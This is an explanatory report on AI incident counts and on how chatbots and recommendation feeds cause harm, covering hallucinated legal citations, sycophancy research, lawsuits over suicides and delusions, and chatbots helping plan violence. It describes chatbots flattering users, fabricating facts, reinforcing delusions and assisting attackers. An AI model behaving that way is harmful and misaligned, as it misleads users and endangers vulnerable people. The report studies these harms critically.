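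Text was the most common output, with 219 incidents, followed by images with 93, video with 76 and audio with 49. Another 62 incidents involved systems with more than one type of output. Images, video and audio together accounted for 218, one fewer than text, so either group could be larger depending on how one divides the 62 mixed cases.

Text is also a broader category than chatbots. It includes students who cheated with generated essays, and magazines that closed their online submissions after receiving so many machine-written stories. Someone may well have used a chatbot to write these texts, but the people affected never talked to it. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people or organizations that were not using the system.

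The second archive may explain part of the difference from MIT's result, because it covers controversies as well as incidents. Li and colleagues linked 86 of the 499 cases to problems with how developers collected or used data, such as scraping websites without consent. Such disputes often concern language models and rarely involve a scammer. The time span also matters, because Li and colleagues published in 2025 and missed most of that year's deepfake scams.

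Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 incidents and hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, in 56. Hallucination was common only for text, while malicious use was the most frequent problem for every other type of output. They contrast this with an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, which found that most harms were not malicious and affected the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. The earlier analysis used language models to sort incidents, so some of the difference could come from the method.

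The set of 499 incidents excludes self-driving cars and conventional recommendation systems by design, so it allows a comparison of chatbots with deepfakes but not of either with robots. Li and colleagues also caution that deepfake impersonation may be overreported because it is sensational and easy for the public to understand.

### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection that does not depend on the AIID. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process with almost no human review. A commercial news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One of OpenAI's smaller models discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. Another model uses three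 of the articles to write the event's title, summary and labels.

The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The AIID's editors would file many hazards as issues or leave them out. This is one reason the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AIID.

The monitor's "AI system task" labels match the categories in the claim more closely than any other scheme does. They include content generation, interaction support and chatbots, organisation and recommenders, and recognition and object detection. The OECD's published descriptions give no ranking by task. Of 17 entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, six are labelled as content generation, three as chatbots, three as recognition and one as recommenders, while four have no task label.

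Seventeen entries are far too few for a ranking, but none of the three labelled as chatbots is about a person harmed by a conversation with a chatbot. One is a scientific study warning about overreliance on language models, and another reports privacy concerns about Meta's new Muse agent. According to the OECD's summaries, neither has caused harm. The third is about researchers who used AI assistants to show that a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment could reveal how people voted.

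An entry can also have several task labels, and the study on overreliance counts under both chatbots and content generation. The recognition label covers military drones, the misuse of facial data and possibly self-driving cars, so even complete totals by task would not show whether chatbots outnumber vehicles. The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and health, which are not divided by type of system.

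Counts that include lawsuits also bring up copyright. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports for the insurance trade on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. The headline gives copyright the same prominence as deepfakes, but the AIID editors' roundups have no separate group for it.

### Software outside the three named kinds

The claim covers chatbots, recommendation systems and automated posting tools, but much harmful software is none of these. The clearest example is facial recognition, which compares a face in one image with a collection of photographs and returns likely matches that police may treat as a lead. In Incident 1416, an apparent false match reportedly led to the arrest of a Tennessee woman for fraud in North Dakota, and she spent months in jail.

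Such cases are also hard to place in Paligo's categories, which include a separate one for CCTV. Software does the matching, but the image may come from a surveillance camera. Paligo does not say which category it used for its own example, a wrongful arrest in Detroit.

Scoring systems are another large omission. They rate people for decisions such as hiring, lending or welfare, often without those people knowing. Incident 1575 is an allegation that tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. Most such cases belong in the editors' two groups for public-sector decisions and for profiling, pricing and employment, which together have 23 incidents. That is slightly more than the chatbot group has, although a few of the 23 involve chatbots.

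### The ranking that the evidence supports

Synthetic media is the largest group among incidents since 2023, by a wide margin. MIT and Cybernews both find that it accounts for around half of recent incidents, and the editors' groups are consistent with that. The National uses a narrower definition and finds a smaller but still large share. The main exception is Li and colleagues, who find a near tie between synthetic media and all generated text.

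Which group ranks second is less certain. Among the 2026 additions, chatbots are about level with vehicles and robots if only harm through conversation is counted, but clearly ahead if false citations and similar errors are included.

Vehicles and mobile robots probably still account for more incidents than chatbots across the whole database. Paligo's percentages imply about 212 incidents for vehicles and mobile robots and about 60 for ChatGPT. In Cybernews's figures for 2025, Grok, Claude and Gemini together appeared almost as often as ChatGPT. If that ratio held for every year, the four products would have about 117 incidents in total. Other chatbots, such as Character.AI's companions and the customer service bots of airlines and banks, would need about 95 more for chatbots to match vehicles and mobile robots. That is possible, particularly since many records don't name a product, but nobody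 has published a count that shows it.

The evidence for the other two kinds of software is more limited. Recommendation systems had as many incidents as autonomous driving in a sample from 2021, but none of the later counts includes a total for them. No count from any period includes a total for automated posting tools, so only examples support including them in the claim.

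## How do chatbots cause harm?

Chatbots cause harm in three main ways. People act on false answers, a chatbot's agreement strengthens a user's delusion or despair, or someone planning violence gets help from a chatbot and nobody alerts the police. The evidence is strongest for false answers, because courts and regulators have established the facts in several cases. Most of what is known about individual deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits that have not reached trial.

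### False answers that people act on

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that learns from a huge collection of documents to predict how a text continues. It learns frequent patterns, such as grammar, much more reliably than isolated facts. It can therefore produce a correctly formatted court citation, with two parties, a volume and a page number, for a case that does not exist.

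In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation for why models produce false statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen such a birthday only once in training has little basis for telling the right date from a wrong one. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

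Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has some chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing always gives a higher average score. The researchers propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

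Access to real documents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of leading chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors. The chatbots altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. The BBC tested older models, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

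The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

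Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when it was part of the airline's website. He also said customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

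It is doubtful that Air Canada's chatbot was a language model that invented a policy, though the case is often cited as an example of this. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It may have been an older kind of program that gave out a badly written stored answer. The ruling establishes that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers, whatever the technical cause of the error.

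Invented court citations are a clearer example of fabrication. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited six non-existent decisions. One of the lawyers had found the cases with ChatGPT and then asked it whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. Asking again is a poor check because the second answer comes from the same model and can also be fabricated.

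Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI fabrications in court filings. It contained 509 cases in early November 2025 and has kept growing. It includes only fabrications that someone noticed and a court addressed, so the true number must be higher. Professional training is evidently not enough to prevent these errors. According to the newsletter Misaligned, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina resigned in 2026 after a judge found fabricated quotations and erroneous citations in a brief. He said he had lost an earlier version, panicked and had AI rewrite it.

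The lawyers' opponents and judges could look up the missing cases, but errors in a confidential file are harder to catch. In September 2024 the Victorian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator of an Australian state, published an investigation of a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. The worker's report presented a doll as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys, although the father had reportedly used the doll for sexual purposes.

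The commissioner found that the report played down the risk to the child, but that this had not changed the outcome of the case. The worker had also disclosed names and sensitive details to OpenAI by typing them into ChatGPT. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff. Unlike the invented citations, the doll was real, but ChatGPT's text misrepresented its significance, an error that a check for made-up facts would have missed.

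False or incomplete medical advice can do physical harm, though the cases so far rest on untested allegations. In one listed on the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT attributed worsening dizziness and pain to minor causes and discouraged a hospital visit. Doctors later found a massive blood clot in both lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers another suit, over the death of a woman after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that better advice would have changed the outcome, which is much harder to prove than a financial loss such as a refused refund.

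### Agreement that reinforces beliefs or distress

After the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model using people's judgements. In the standard method, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on that prediction. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy and helpfulness. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and validate users *sycophancy*.

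On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that, by the company's own account, validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and later concluded that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests and in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

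The most detailed measurements of the effect on ordinary users come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and measured how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Models' average endorsement | Human comparison |
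|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% above the human rate | 39% |
| Posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0%, by selection |
| Statements describing harmful actions, such as deceiving someone | 6,560 | 47% | none given |

The paper's headline figure is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average gap across the three results, in percentage points. It can't be an ordinary relative increase, because the human rate in the Reddit comparison was zero. That comparison also makes humans look stricter than they generally are, since Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that the forum had condemned. It is still striking that models took the writer's side in half of these cases.

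The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would consider them at fault, and read either a supportive or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that had been set either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them.

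After the live conversations, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28% respectively. Participants also rated the supportive answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence on their judgement.

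Users prefer chatbots that flatter them, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave sycophancy uncorrected. A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings and repeat visits will tend to see sycophancy as an improvement.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral condition, which they left out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare supportive replies only with critical ones, and some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more humble. The experiments also measured participants' intentions straight after a single conversation and did not check whether they later apologised. They did not study people with delusions or suicidal thoughts. They make it more plausible that a chatbot's agreement can worsen such conditions, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

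Long conversations may strengthen the effect. A chatbot generates each answer from the conversation so far, so an answer that affirms a false belief becomes part of the input for the next one. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

OpenAI was slow to see how serious such conversations could become. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. The article also describes a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study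 too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects.

### The lawsuits over suicides and delusions

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his main confidant, discouraged him from seeking help and helped him plan his death. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Stokel-Walker, they also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and his father testified to the US Senate that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm.

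OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court response, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. Both sides' numbers could be correct, because a chatbot that urges someone to call a crisis line is also mentioning suicide. But 100 such messages do not cancel out a harmful one, and we cannot tell from the counts whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

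Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. One, a Californian with bipolar disorder, says the chatbot validated his belief that he was Jesus. He survived a suicide attempt. Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. He had told ChatGPT he feared she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot encouraged this belief.

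In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes eight of them. Five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of whom were minors. By late July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, and the litigation could last for years.

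The Soelberg case is also going ahead in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because the related state cases would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His decision concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

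An earlier case, against Character.AI, ended without an answer to that question. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to its chatbots. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in 2025, but the parties settled. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is seeking a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

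State governments have since sued OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is deception. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. They also allege that it deliberately used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not be read as eight independent investigations.

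OpenAI is the most frequent defendant, but Google also faces a suit, now in federal court in California. A North Carolina couple allege that the Gemini chatbot on a school laptop drew their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused a death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in the negligence and wrongful death claims, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case. It also says it is unclear whether courts will apply strict product liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Strict liability covers products, and courts have usually treated software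 as a service.

### How many users are in crisis?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI gave its estimates as shares of ChatGPT's weekly users. The last column of the table converts these shares to numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
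|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding the numbers together could count some users twice. Press reports sometimes confuse the figures. Stokel-Walker, for example, gives about 500,000 users a week for psychosis and suicidal thoughts combined, less than half of OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent alone.

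These estimates cover people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Many would have been in crisis anyway. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users even if it makes nobody worse. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and the conversation may help some of them.

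The figures could also be too low or too high as a count of people in crisis. OpenAI's systems can miss a user who hides their intentions, and can misread fiction or a question about a friend. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. To estimate harm, researchers would need to compare what happens over time to similar people who do and do not use chatbots. Still, if ChatGPT responded badly to just 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that would be 12,000 people.

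### Help for people planning violence

A chatbot can help someone who intends harm by answering practical questions or encouraging the plan. Developers train their models to refuse, but the refusals are unreliable. According to Misaligned, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found in a test that eight in ten popular chatbots regularly helped users plan violent attacks. The test does not show how many attackers use chatbots or whether those attackers could have found the same information elsewhere.

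A victim's widow alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

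Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, the suspect described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database. An automated system flagged the chats, staff reviewed them, and OpenAI banned the account. OpenAI did not consider the threat credible and imminent, so it contacted the Canadian police only after the attack. In April, seven victims' families sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous and that the company decided not to warn the police, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*.

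OpenAI's published policy in 2025 was to send conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers. The reviewers could ban the user, and could refer the case to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The families essentially complain that the threshold for referral was too high, or that OpenAI applied it badly.

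The main argument for a high threshold for reporting users to the police is that real attackers are extremely rare. Suppose one in a million of 800 million users is planning an attack, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 720 real planners and about 800,000 other people. Reporting all of them would overwhelm the police, expose private conversations and send officers to the homes of novelists and people with intrusive thoughts. Some people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone.

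That argument is weaker for Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's staff had already read the chats and thought them serious enough for a ban, so the police would have received one reviewed case rather than many automatic alerts. A ban also does little to protect anyone if the user can open another account or carry on without a chatbot. But warning signs are easier to recognise after an attack than before one. A fair assessment would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI bans and how many of those users go on to hurt someone.

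Reviewing conversations also takes staff. The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If that is right, lowering the threshold for calling the police would achieve little without more reviewers.

American law is not yet clear on this. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but certain relationships are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company has no comparable relationship with most users, but it may hold equally alarming information.

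Courts can also intervene when the possible victim comes forward. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a precaution and did not establish that her allegations were true.

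### Safeguards and benefits

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, and has consulted more than 90 physicians on its approach. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says ChatGPT also encourages users in distress to contact a professional or someone they trust. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025.

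A newer safeguard addresses warning signs spread over several conversations. ChatGPT writes short safety summaries of earlier chats, which it can consider in later ones. OpenAI reports that this improved the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These gains are relative, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 91% or from 30% to 46%.

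Some outside evidence also suggests progress. The MIT Media Lab tested a later OpenAI model in simulated mental health crises and found it significantly better than its predecessor. But simulations cannot show whether fewer real users come to harm. Most of the deaths in the lawsuits involve older models, so the cases provide little evidence about how dangerous current models are.

Chatbots also help some users, but incident counts don't include this. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a critical review in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and self-harm, but also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness among the possible benefits.

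A chatbot's persuasiveness can weaken false beliefs as well as feed delusions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to argue against the theory, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

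The best clinical evidence comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users diagnosed with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, considerably more than in the waiting group. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are receiving treatment often improve for that reason alone. The researchers had trained Therabot on dialogues written with clinicians. Staff also monitored its conversations and stepped in when necessary, which companies do not do for most users of general chatbots.

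## How do recommendation systems cause harm?

Recommendation systems determine who sees harmful material, some of which is now made by AI, and how often and in what order they see it. They rarely create the material themselves, so their contribution is harder to isolate than a chatbot's. Field experiments show that changing a feed can slightly shift adults' political opinions and their hostility towards opponents. The claim that feeds damage teenagers' mental health rests largely on lawsuits, only a few of which have reached a verdict.

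### How ranking works

A large platform holds far more posts than anyone could look at, so it narrows them down in stages. It first gathers perhaps a few hundred candidates, such as posts from accounts the user follows and posts popular with similar users. A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, share or finish watching each one. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The user's reactions become data for later predictions. Gizmodo notes that on Instagram these reactions include clicks and extra milliseconds spent on a post.

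Suppose a 14-year-old has recently watched a few dieting videos. The platform scores each video it might recommend by taking the chance that she will like it and adding the chance that she will watch it to the end, multiplied by a weight, *w*.

| Candidate | Chance of a like | Chance of finishing | Score if *w* = 3 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's birthday video | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
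| Football highlights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Extreme diet video | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.70 | 0.60 |

If the platform gives finishing a weight of 3, the diet video comes first, even though she will almost certainly not like it. With a weight of 1, it comes last.

The improvement may not last. If she scrolls down and watches the diet video, the system might raise its estimate for similar videos from 0.55 to 0.75. The next one would then score 0.80 and go to the top despite the lower weight. The formula doesn't measure harm, so a more reliable fix would add something other than engagement, such as a penalty for posts that promote disordered eating or a limit on how many of them appear in a row.

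### TikTok, Facebook adverts and Amazon

Seven French families are suing TikTok in Créteil, near Paris, according to Reuters' *French families sue TikTok over alleged failure to remove harmful content* (2024). They say TikTok's algorithm showed their teenage children videos promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Two of the teenagers took their own lives at 15. DW reports that the families' lawyer told a French broadcaster they want a court to recognise TikTok's legal liability as a company offering a product to consumers.

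French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in November 2025 into whether TikTok had promoted suicide, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit. The centre's *France* (2026) reports that sixteen families filed a further complaint in May 2026, and that five of them had lost daughters to suicide. TikTok denies the allegations and says it removes most content that breaks its rules before anyone views it. That defence does not cover videos that follow the rules but cause harm through repetition.

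None of these steps establishes what the algorithm showed each teenager or whether it contributed to the deaths. TikTok's viewing records could probably establish the first. The second is much harder to establish, because a teenager already in distress may search for such videos, and watching them may then make the distress worse.

The evidence about Facebook's job adverts is stronger, because researchers can buy adverts and see who receives them. Paligo cites reports from 2023 that Facebook showed job adverts disproportionately to men, whatever targeting the advertiser had chosen. But whether an advert is shown more to men or to women depends on the job. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought adverts for different jobs with the same targeting. The audience was 90% male for lumber industry jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs.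 In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users.

This can happen without the employer asking for it. The employer chooses who is eligible to see the advert and sets a goal, such as clicks, and Facebook then selects viewers from the eligible group. Suppose an employer makes an advert for mechanics available to 10,000 men and 10,000 women and pays for 10,000 views. The system predicts from past behaviour that 3% of the men and 2% of the women will click. An even split would produce 250 clicks, but showing the advert only to men would produce 300. A system that simply maximised clicks would therefore exclude every woman because of a difference of one percentage point. Real predictions vary from person to person, so the skew is usually less extreme. But women who never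 see the advert cannot click on it, so the system gets little evidence to correct its estimate.

Prices can have the same effect. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, and it reached over 20% more men than women. Women who saw it were no less likely than men to click. Other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so a system designed to keep costs down showed the advert to more men.

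Paligo reports that Amazon's recommendation algorithm was "found to be boosting its own products over more relevant results", but doesn't say who found this. The best-known evidence is a 2021 report by the news site The Markup, which found that Amazon often placed its own brands and exclusive products above competitors with better ratings. Amazon denied favouring its own brands in search results. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar allegation in an antitrust suit in 2023.

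Anyone can see where a product ranks, but it is harder to find out why. Amazon's own products may rank well because they are cheap or arrive quickly, which many shoppers want. A company could also raise a product's score because it makes more profit on it, and shoppers would see only the resulting order. The harm in this case is mainly financial, to shoppers who buy a worse product and to sellers who lose a sale.

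### What happens when researchers change a feed

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of ranking by giving similar people different feeds. An early experiment kept nearly two million daily active Twitter accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the personalised feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The experiment measured what people saw but did not test whether their beliefs changed.

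During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds affected their political attitudes. The changes lasted three months, and each of the main experiments included more than 20,000 people. Some users received chronological feeds, and others saw fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Meta presented the results as further evidence that its platforms' features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

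The null results are important, but they do not show that the algorithm is harmless. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in ordinary feeds, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiments began.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned about 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, it made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching the other way had no comparable effect,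 and neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) explains part of this asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to a chronological feed. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

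Other researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without a platform's cooperation. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X for ten days. They moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up some users' feeds and down others'. The reordering changed feelings towards the opposing party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, with warmer feelings among people who saw fewer such posts. It also changed how much anger and sadness people reported while using the feed, but not their emotions after the experiment. The researchers found no measurable effect on engagement.

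In the longest of these tests, Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 adults to the ordinary feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts or added reliable news, and one also demoted toxic material. Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years.

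Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy towards the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which is evidence against the idea that a less divisive feed always reduces the time users spend on a platform.

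The polarisation result needs some caution because it passed the conventional 5% threshold in a study with ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size, which makes a chance result less likely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on phones, so changing a whole platform could have a larger effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) adds evidence from controlled experiments outside real platforms, in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation.

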